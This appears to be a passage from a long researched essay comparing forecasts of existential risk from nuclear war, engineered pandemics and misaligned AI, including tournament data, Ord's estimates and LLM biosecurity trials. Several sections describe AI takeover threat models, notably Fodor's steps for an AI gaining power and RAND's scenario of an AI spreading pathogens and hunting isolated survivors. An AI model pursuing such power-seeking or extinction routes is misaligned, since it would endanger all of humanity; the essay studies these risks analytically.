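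The limit is also less strict than it looks because the categories overlap. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Some of them may have counted a pandemic that terrorists engineered with an AI's help as an AI catastrophe, and a guardian with the short list would stop it anyway. Adding misaligned AI to the list would not necessarily cover the full 67%, because some of that risk comes from people using AI as a weapon, or from AI that fails in a critical system without pursuing any goal of its own.

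The tournament's participants also rated AI as more dangerous when they imagined faster progress. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters were asked to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If their other estimates stayed the same, the short list's share of extinction risk would fall from 8% to around 4% or 5%.

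### The 2008 survey and Ord's later view

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out an early survey of existential risk in Oxford in 2008. Respondents put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 5% from superintelligent AI and 2.05% from natural or engineered pandemics, so pandemic risk was about two-fifths of AI risk. The ratio is about a third in Ord's table and among the tournament's experts, but only about a thirtieth among the superforecasters. People who study these dangers professionally seem to have given roughly the same estimate of their relative size for well over a decade.

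Ord reviewed his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He concluded that existential risk from climate change had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the changes in risk from pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers. He had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far.

On climate, emissions were heading well below the worst path scientists had considered. The United Nations' climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes made extreme warming less likely, and extreme warming had accounted for most of the existential risk from climate change.

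On nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was due to expire in February 2026. The foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He had originally rated the existential risk so low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow.

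Covid had shown that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and laboratories continued research that made existing pathogens more dangerous. Ord also worried that language models would help more people engineer a virus.

His view of AI reflected the leading systems of the time, which had changed from game-playing agents to language models. These had been trained on a lot of text about human values and were not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

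These changes would hardly affect the calculation based on his 2020 table. Tripling the nuclear estimate and cutting the climate estimate to a third would raise the short list's share from about 16% to 17%. Only new figures for pandemics or AI would change the share noticeably, and those were the two risks where he saw no clear direction.

### How severity changes the share

The table shows the share of total risk that each source gives to each of the two lists. The tournament figures are the listed risks divided by the stated total, and the ranges for Ord reflect the different ways of doing the arithmetic. The shares for the extended list are upper estimates because the questions about AI also covered disasters in which the AI was not misaligned.

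| Source | What counts | Short list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of people | 53% | 77% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of people | 55% | Parts exceed the total |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Death of over 10% of people | At most about 70% | Not estimated |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Death of over 10% of people | At most about 33% | Not estimated |
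| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 8% | 46% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Extinction | 26% | 76% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 16–21% | 69–81% |

The short list's share falls at the higher threshold because forecasters think its hazards are much better at killing many people than at killing everyone. Dividing each extinction estimate by the matching catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how often a catastrophe of that kind would go on to cause extinction:

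| Cause of the catastrophe | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 54 | 1 in 15 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 80 | 1 in 3 |
| AI | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| Any cause | 1 in 9 | 1 in 3 |

By the superforecasters' estimates, the short list accounts for 53% of catastrophe risk but about 8% of extinction risk. The second share is lower because about 1.75% of the list's catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 11% of all catastrophes. Multiplying 53% by the ratio of these two rates (1.75 ÷ 11) gives about 8%.

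Geography accounts for much of the difference. Many forecasters thought that even killing a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take either a great many strikes on cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and leave people alive on remote islands and in the Arctic. One team in the tournament argued that humanity could survive even the worst possible bioweapon if a single tribe cut itself off completely.

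A hostile AI might not have the same limits, because it could kill survivors it saw as a threat or make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal. Sceptics in the tournament replied that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote jungles who posed no danger to it. Still, both groups thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. The 2008 survey went further, putting the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people at 5%, the same as the chance that it would kill everyone.

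The experts' short list keeps more of its share because they are much more pessimistic about engineered pathogens. The gap between biorisk experts and superforecasters grows with the severity of the outbreak. Superforecasters give a 4% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the experts give 10.25%. The experts' estimate is about four times as high as the superforecasters' for a pathogen that kills more than 10% of humanity, and a hundred times as high for extinction.

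Clancy found a similar pattern when he converted the forecasts into yearly risks from new biological technology. The experts' estimate was about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and about 140 times for extinction. The two groups differ most over whether an engineered pandemic could reach the last few thousand people, which matters a great deal for extinction risk but hardly at all for a death toll of 10%.

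## How errors in the estimates change the share

Every share given so far is one doubtful estimate divided by another, so its accuracy depends on how the errors in the two estimates are related. If Ord overestimates the risk from every hazard by a factor of three, the risk the guardian removes and the total risk both fall to a third of their estimated values, and the share stays about the same. The share changes considerably if he overestimates only the risk from AI by that factor.

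### Errors that cancel

When the rows are simply added, the share depends only on how the risk on the list compares with the risk off it:

share = r ÷ (1 + r), where r = listed risk ÷ unlisted risk

In Ord's table, r is 3.43 ÷ 15.55, or 0.22, which gives the short list an 18% share. Multiplying every row by the same number leaves r unchanged. If the hazards are independent, however, this scaling changes the share slightly, because larger risks overlap more. Tripling every row then lowers the share from 16% to 13%, and cutting every row to a third raises it to 17.5%.

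The same thing happened in a real survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction through AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

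The change of wording cut the total by a factor of 750,000, yet AI's share of it only rose from 40% to 50%. These shares are ratios of medians, and AI is one row, so they don't prove that shares are always this stable. But people can evidently be very bad at judging the absolute size of a risk and still be fairly consistent about its relative size.

### Ord's factor of three

The next table applies Ord's margin of error, a factor of three either way, to one row at a time and gives the short list's new share of the summed rows. The share is 18% before any change.

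| Row that changes | Cut to a third | Tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 28% | 9% |
| Engineered pandemics | 7% | 39% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 20% | 13% |
| Other human-made risks | 19% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | 18% | 19% |

The share changes most when the estimates for listed and unlisted hazards are wrong in opposite directions. If both hazards on the short list are a third as likely as Ord thinks and everything else is three times as likely, r falls by a factor of nine and the share drops to 2.4%. The opposite errors raise it to 66.5%. For the extended list, the share ranges from 21% to 96%.

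Errors are unlikely to align this way. Suppose each of the four largest rows is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low, independently of the others. The short list's share is then between 8% and 28% in about half of the 81 possible combinations, and above 50% in only four. So if Ord's threefold margin is wide enough, the short list probably covers less than half of existential risk.

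### How far forecasters disagree

The margin looks small compared with the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. According to titotal, AI experts' estimates of the same risk over just the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The spread is huge even without the few eccentric answers that can produce a range like that. Without the zeros and the top and bottom 5% of answers, the highest estimate of yearly extinction risk from AI is about 490,000 times the lowest. For nuclear weapons, the highest is about 5,800 times the lowest.

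Five of the 157 forecasts of total extinction risk were exactly zero, as were 7 of 163 for AI, 10 of 161 for nuclear weapons and 9 of 159 for natural hazards other than pathogens. Superforecasters gave 25 of these 31 answers. Those who answered zero presumably meant that the risk was negligible, since nobody can be certain that humanity will survive the century. Taken literally, a total of zero makes the guardian's share undefined, because calculating the share requires dividing by the total.

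A general tendency towards optimism or pessimism would mostly cancel out of the share, because it would affect the estimates for all hazards about equally. A belief specifically about AI would change the share, and the wider spread of estimates for AI suggests that at least some of the disagreement is of this kind.

### The optimizer's curse

Random errors can also push estimates in a predictable direction. When someone ranks several things using unreliable estimates, the top one often ranks first partly because its estimate was too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Companies bidding in an auction face a version of it, since the winner tends to be the one that most overestimated the prize's value.

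In June 2026 titotal applied the idea to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, using a simple simulation:

1. The computer draws true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law, under which there are many small threats and very few large ones. The smallest possible threat has a probability of 1 in 10 million.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the resulting estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
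3. It ranks the estimates, picks the highest and compares it with the truth.

Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold, which titotal describes as more than 50,000. Typically, the top-ranked threat had an estimated risk of 1 in 100 and a true risk of about 1 in a million. The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the settings. Ranking only ten threats reduces it to about 1,000-fold, while each tenfold increase in the typical error multiplies it by about 100.

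The choice of a power law is the weakest part, as titotal admits. Earthquakes, war deaths and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws over some range, but those power laws relate large and small events of one kind, not different kinds of risk such as pandemics and AI. The typical error of a factor of 100 comes from the spread of survey answers, which is not a measured error.

One commenter thought the model's settings fully explained the result, because true threats must differ by far more than a factor of 100 and estimates are probably less noisy than in the model. Averaging many people's answers should also remove some of the noise. In reply, titotal ran the model with a wider range of threats and smaller errors and still found a median overestimate of over 100.

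Another commenter objected that the model's assumptions almost rule out serious threats. With the default settings, the chance that a given threat truly exceeds 1% is 1 in 100,000, so there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 does. The simulation therefore can't reveal much about whether AI really poses a 10% risk. A third commenter pointed out that evaluators of health charities can discount a surprising result because they know roughly how well a typical programme works, but nobody knows what a typical existential threat looks like.

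The model also ranks a different risk first in nearly every run, whereas AI, pandemics and nuclear war stay near the top of real rankings. According to titotal, researchers in a close-knit community may have picked up the same early overestimate from one another. The commenter who thought the model ruled out serious threats called this an extraordinary claim that needed much more evidence. In the commenter's view, people came to worry about AI independently, often before anyone had put numbers on the risks. It remains unclear how much weight to give the broad agreement between Ord and the tournament's experts, but it would be unwise to treat them as fully independent.

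A second version of the model gives the most relevant result for the share. It has 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, and 50 "speculative" ones, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but is actually a quarter as dangerous. The estimates therefore exaggerate the speculative threat by a factor of 700 relative to the grounded one.

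An error like that doesn't cancel. Suppose Ord's four largest rows are all speculative and need dividing by 700, while the others are correct:

| | Ord's table | Four largest rows divided by 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rows | 19.0% | 0.35% |
| Short list's share | 18% | 30% |
| Extended list's share | 71% | 34% |

Total risk falls about 55-fold, while the short list's share less than doubles. Nuclear war now makes up about 95% of the risk on the list. Adding AI to the mandate, which made a very large difference before, now makes little. If engineered pandemics are a grounded threat after all, so that their row stays at 1 in 30, the short list's share rises to 93%.

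There is no good reason to adopt 700 as a real correction, but the direction seems plausible. Another bias points the same way, because modesty inflates people's estimates of the risks they understand least. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows little about volcanoes for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The friend wants to sound humble and says 5%, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

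### Lower estimates for AI and pandemics

James Fodor argued in an essay soon after *The Precipice* came out that two of Ord's largest risk estimates were far too high. Fodor splits each catastrophe into steps, estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies those chances together.

For human extinction through an engineered pandemic within a century, his steps are:

- a pathogen capable of it is biologically possible (1%);
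- scientists become able to make it (10%);
- someone actually makes and releases it (20%);
- public health measures fail in every major country (10%);
- tests, treatments and vaccines all come too late (10%).

The result is 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. For misaligned AI, Fodor gives a 50% chance that someone builds AI better than humans at essentially everything. Fodor then gives a 10% chance to each of three further steps: the AI gains the power to take over, it has a reason to do so, and it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

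He argues that a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave only about 7,000 alive. Even the deadliest strain of Ebola kills only about 90% of those it infects. Changing one property of a virus also tends to affect the others. When researchers adapted a bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, none of the ferrets that caught it that way died. An attacker would need to test the pathogen on many people without anyone noticing. Better biotechnology also helps the much larger number of people working on cures.

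On AI, Fodor thinks that gaining power takes loyalty and cooperation as well as intelligence. He also doubts that an advanced AI would necessarily pursue a single goal as hard as it could, or that its aims would stay fixed forever once it had taken control. His list of the weaknesses of deep learning systems is now dated. But he already gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving, so raising that to 100% would only double his final figure.

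Errors multiply in long chains like these. If each of the five steps for pandemics were three times as likely, the final risk would be 243 times as high. titotal notes that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver had probably underestimated how much success at one stage improved the odds at the next. Fodor correctly makes each step conditional on the earlier ones, but those conditional probabilities are hard to judge, and he says nobody should take the numbers very seriously. His pandemic figure also covers only extinction, so it is narrower than Ord's.

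Putting only Fodor's two figures into Ord's table cuts the short list's share to 1.8% and the extended list's to 2.6%. Almost all the remaining risk is then in the rows for unforeseen and other human-made risks, which Fodor did not reassess. If someone equally sceptical set both rows to zero, the shares would rise to 27% and 41%. Scepticism about existential risk in general therefore doesn't imply any particular view of how much the list covers.

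### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Some critics would not use the estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to cite similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction through AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, which works tolerably for asteroids because they obey known physics, but no such theory exists for technological progress or for losing control of a machine. The third is to offer a personal judgement and rely on one's record.

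A forecaster's good record is little evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate, as a thought experiment shows. One forecaster knows the true probability of everything. Another knows just as much but never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% confident of telling them apart, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. Never going below 1% would also distort the share, because it raises the estimates of the smallest risks most.

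Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on estimates that nobody can justify to those affected. They do not object to forecasting as research or as a guide for private decisions. A mandate for a guardian would be an extreme case of such a restriction. They prefer policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk from AI turns out to be negligible.

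A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it, and that a good policy should also hold up if the risk is high. A more general defence of rough numbers, which titotal recounts before arguing against it, is that a guess uses what people already know. Most people don't know the population of Tanzania, for example, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion. But titotal points out that a probability of extinction has no sensible lower limit, so a guess can be wrong by almost any amount.

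Shares are easier to defend than levels here because they at least lie between 0% and 100%. The people writing a mandate would also have to compare hazards somehow, and leaving AI off the list because its probability is too uncertain would still be a decision about AI. The critics' argument is a strong objection to treating 18% as a finding, or to choosing between two designs because one scores 16% and the other 20%. It is a weaker objection to conclusions that would hold even if the estimates were far off, such as the conclusion that the result depends on the figures for AI and engineered pandemics.

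### Forecasts of AI progress

The tournament is one partial test of its participants' judgement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
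| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters especially. But both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Later forecasters have done better on AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

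The tournament's superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction through AI when they imagined faster progress, so anyone who accepts their reasoning should probably raise the AI row and lower the short list's share. But a high score in mathematics is not evidence that an AI would seize control or that people would fail to stop it, and the two sides differ mostly on those questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks. It also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that moved slowly. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general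 intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

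## Engineered pandemics and nuclear war as sources of existential risk

A pandemic or a nuclear war has to go through several steps to destroy humanity's future. It has to happen, it has to kill people on an enormous scale, and the survivors then have to be too few to continue or fail to rebuild. The existential risk is the product of the three probabilities:

existential risk = P(event) × P(mass death, given the event) × P(no recovery, given mass death)

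The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this chain. Historians have records of wars, laboratory accidents and attacks, and scientists can model how many people would starve after a nuclear war. But nobody has seen a global civilisation collapse, let alone fail to recover. A guardian would try to prevent the initial event, but how much existential risk that removes depends on how likely the later steps are to follow.

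### Three models of extinction by bioweapon

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the risk of human extinction from bioweapons in three ways to see whether money is better spent preventing the worst attacks than ordinary ones. They call their estimates initial guesses.

In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The survey's question was the right one, but nobody had checked whether the respondents were good at judging probabilities.

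Another model estimates the risk from research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In 2015 the firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accident in such research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume the United States does a quarter of the research. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

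The last model extrapolates from the historical pattern of deaths from terrorism and war. Chemical and biological attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, so roughly 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. The same method suggests that 1 war in 10,000 would be that deadly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bioweapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of those wars, and that a tenth of biological attacks or wars on this scale would eventually lead to extinction as society broke down.

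| Model | Assumed frequency of events | Assumed chance of extinction afterwards | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | Not estimated separately | Not estimated separately | 2% (by 2100) |
| Dangerous research | 0.016–0.8% chance of a pandemic a year | 1 in 10,000 pandemics | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Terrorism | One attack a year | 1 in 10 that kill over 5 billion | 0.014% |
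| Biological warfare | One war of any kind every two years | 1 in 10 that kill over 5 billion | 0.005% |

The survey's estimate is about 140 times the highest of the other estimates and 12,500 times the lowest. Replacing Ord's 1 in 30 with the 2% in his table lowers the short list's share of the summed rows from 18% to 12%. Using the terrorism figure lowers it to 0.7%, most of it from nuclear war.

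The risk depends heavily on the assumed chance that a pandemic causes extinction. The top of the range for dangerous research implies an expected 0.8 pandemics a century. To reach Ord's 1 in 30, about 1 in 24 of those pandemics would have to be existential, rather than 1 in 10,000. At the bottom of the range, the risk would be only 1.6% a century even if every pandemic were existential. An estimate like Ord's therefore has to include dangers well beyond a typical accident in the research that Gryphon assessed.

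Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the models based on past data conservative because they leave out what worries the two most, new technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They also argue that uncertainty about a very low risk estimate should usually raise it. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a model that puts the risk at 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the real risk is 1 in 100. Their overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

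### From an outbreak to the last survivors

Disease has wiped out some species, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island, and it has nearly wiped out entire peoples. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite population losses of 86% among the Massachusett and 98% among the Western Abenaki after Europeans brought new diseases to North America. These were small populations without immunity, and several diseases often struck them together. A 98% loss worldwide would still leave about 160 million people.

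To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote communities, kill people with rare genetic resistance, and defeat every attempt at detection and treatment. Evolution may also select against the deadliest diseases, since a pathogen that kills its hosts often spreads less well. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that each of the worst properties already exists in some disease, though no disease has them all, and that engineers might be able to combine them.

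Unless it escaped by accident, someone would also have to want to release such a pathogen. At least one country had a bioweapons programme in most years of the last century, but there is no evidence that any of these countries tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction but lacked the ability. An accident could also start a catastrophe. In 2024 Ord said that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory, and that the pandemic may have killed more than 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity.

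In a 2025 study, scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for a way that a hostile AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, says his team began with the hypothesis that no such scenario would conclusively threaten extinction, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

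Vermeer's team found that pathogens are a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But his team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would have to find and kill them after society had collapsed, while keeping itself running without human help.

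A terrorist group would probably die in its own pandemic or lose the means to continue the attack. The route to extinction that RAND found most plausible therefore depends on an attacker that a guardian policing the short list would not otherwise stop. Blocking the pathogens would still remove that route, but RAND's result is weaker evidence that human attackers alone pose a high risk.

The 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters also disagreed most about this last step when forecasting pandemics. Natural outbreaks would remain a serious problem even if the short list were policed. In the forecasts that Clancy reports, superforecasters gave a 3.62% chance that a natural outbreak would kill over 1% of humanity by 2100, just below the 4% they gave for an engineered one.

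Better defences could reduce the risk without a guardian. Ord is enthusiastic about genetic sequencing that can detect pathogens in patients or waste water, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. Both should work against pathogens nobody has seen before. They would matter most for a disease that spread widely before anyone fell ill.

### Whether AI makes an attack more likely

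AI could increase the number of people able to start an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their estimates for different levels of AI ability and different safeguards.

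The median expert initially estimated the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

Experts expected safeguards to offset most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A guardian would therefore reduce the risk less if these ordinary precautions were already in place.

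Tests on a computer may reveal little about what people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a randomized trial of laboratory work by 153 people with little experience of it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

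Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did get further through the individual tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62.

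The models often gave participants incorrect information about materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with AI grew less convinced over time that it was helping. The result was very different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. This difference supports an older view, which Clancy cites from a 2014 book on bioweapons, that the main barrier has been skill in biological research, not access to materials.

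The trial's result surprised people who study the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, had collected predictions of it from 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts. The median prediction was a 27% success rate with AI, and the virologists predicted 40%. After learning the result, participants lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would roughly double their estimate if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

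The trial's models are more than a year old, and newer ones may help more. But although the risk of an epidemic might rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, that does not justify multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 by five. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about 1 person in 80,000 worldwide. The extra attackers would mostly be novices, who could probably copy a known virus long before they could design one that reached every isolated community. AI would raise existential risk more by helping an expert team or a government invent something new, and a trial of novices cannot measure that kind of help.

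### How likely a nuclear war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk so far. In the survey, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put it at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and members of the American public at 10%.

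The experts considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly between that and four other rivalries: China and the United States, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas. A guardian with the short list would therefore have to watch all of these places at once. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

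People could also remove much of this risk themselves. The median expert thought that six policies would together halve it. The two most popular were a secure communications network for national leaders and regular reviews of ways to prevent accidental launches, but the median expert thought governments had only a 15% chance of adopting each one.

One reason to distrust these numbers is that superforecasters have given inconsistent estimates. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1.825% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. At a constant yearly rate, that would be about 1.3% over the period that Williams and colleagues asked about. Their superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of a disaster that killed at least 10 million people, which should be at least as likely because any war that killed 800 million would also meet that threshold. The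 two groups may have had different members, and opinions may have changed.

Disagreement can be much larger for a specific event. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

### Nuclear winter and famine

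Famine during a nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions of the war itself. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the food supply after nuclear wars of different sizes. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, gives their estimates as over 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

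CBS News reported that, in the worst case, fires from a nuclear war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. Starvation would be worst in northern countries such as Canada and much of Europe, and mildest in places such as Argentina and Australia, according to *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), a summary from CU Boulder, which was involved in the work.

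The main scientific dispute is about the soot. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon settles or washes out with rain, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above most weather, can remain for years. Whether it gets there depends on what burns and how intensely. If many small fires merge into a firestorm, the column of hot air can lift smoke very high.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two research groups that disagree about whether even a regional nuclear war would cause a global nuclear winter. A team from Rutgers, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research concluded in 2014 that it would, while a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory concluded in 2018 that it would not. The teams made different assumptions about what kind of fires would follow an attack on a crowded city and how much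 soot those fires would produce.

Critics said that the Los Alamos team had included too little fuel, made the wind too strong, stopped the simulation too soon, and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into clouds, which would push the smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team reran the simulation with different amounts of fuel and argued that the simulated winds were gentle enough for a firestorm. It accepted that the effect of cloud formation needed more study, so its result does not safely rule out a nuclear winter.

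The National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after the US Congress asked for an independent review. The committee found that scientists know little about how much flammable material modern cities contain, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. Uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the effects on society. The committee also noted that some earlier studies assumed countries would use all their weapons, when about half is more likely.

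The number of deaths also depends on what people do after the smoke rises. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt only to a limited extent. Other researchers have found that trade, food aid and rapid changes in food production could prevent many, possibly all, of the deaths. But that would require extensive cooperation between countries, some of which had just been at war, and studies of trade predict severe disruption even after a smaller war.

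Both disputes matter less for existential risk than they first appear to. Even if Xia and colleagues are right about the worst case, about 3 billion people could survive, including many in countries that no warhead hit.

### Why nuclear war would probably leave survivors

Vermeer's team at RAND also considered an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He writes in Scientific American that they concluded even this would most likely not cause extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive. Even if the AI chose the most flammable targets, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

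Ord also knew of no solid account of how a war with existing arsenals could permanently end civilisation. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* gives a 20–50% chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years but an existential risk of only about 0.01%. These figures imply that between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 nuclear wars would destroy humanity's potential. Other estimates the charity found range from 0.005% to 1%. The highest is 200 times the lowest, so different views on the chance of war cannot alone explain the disagreement.

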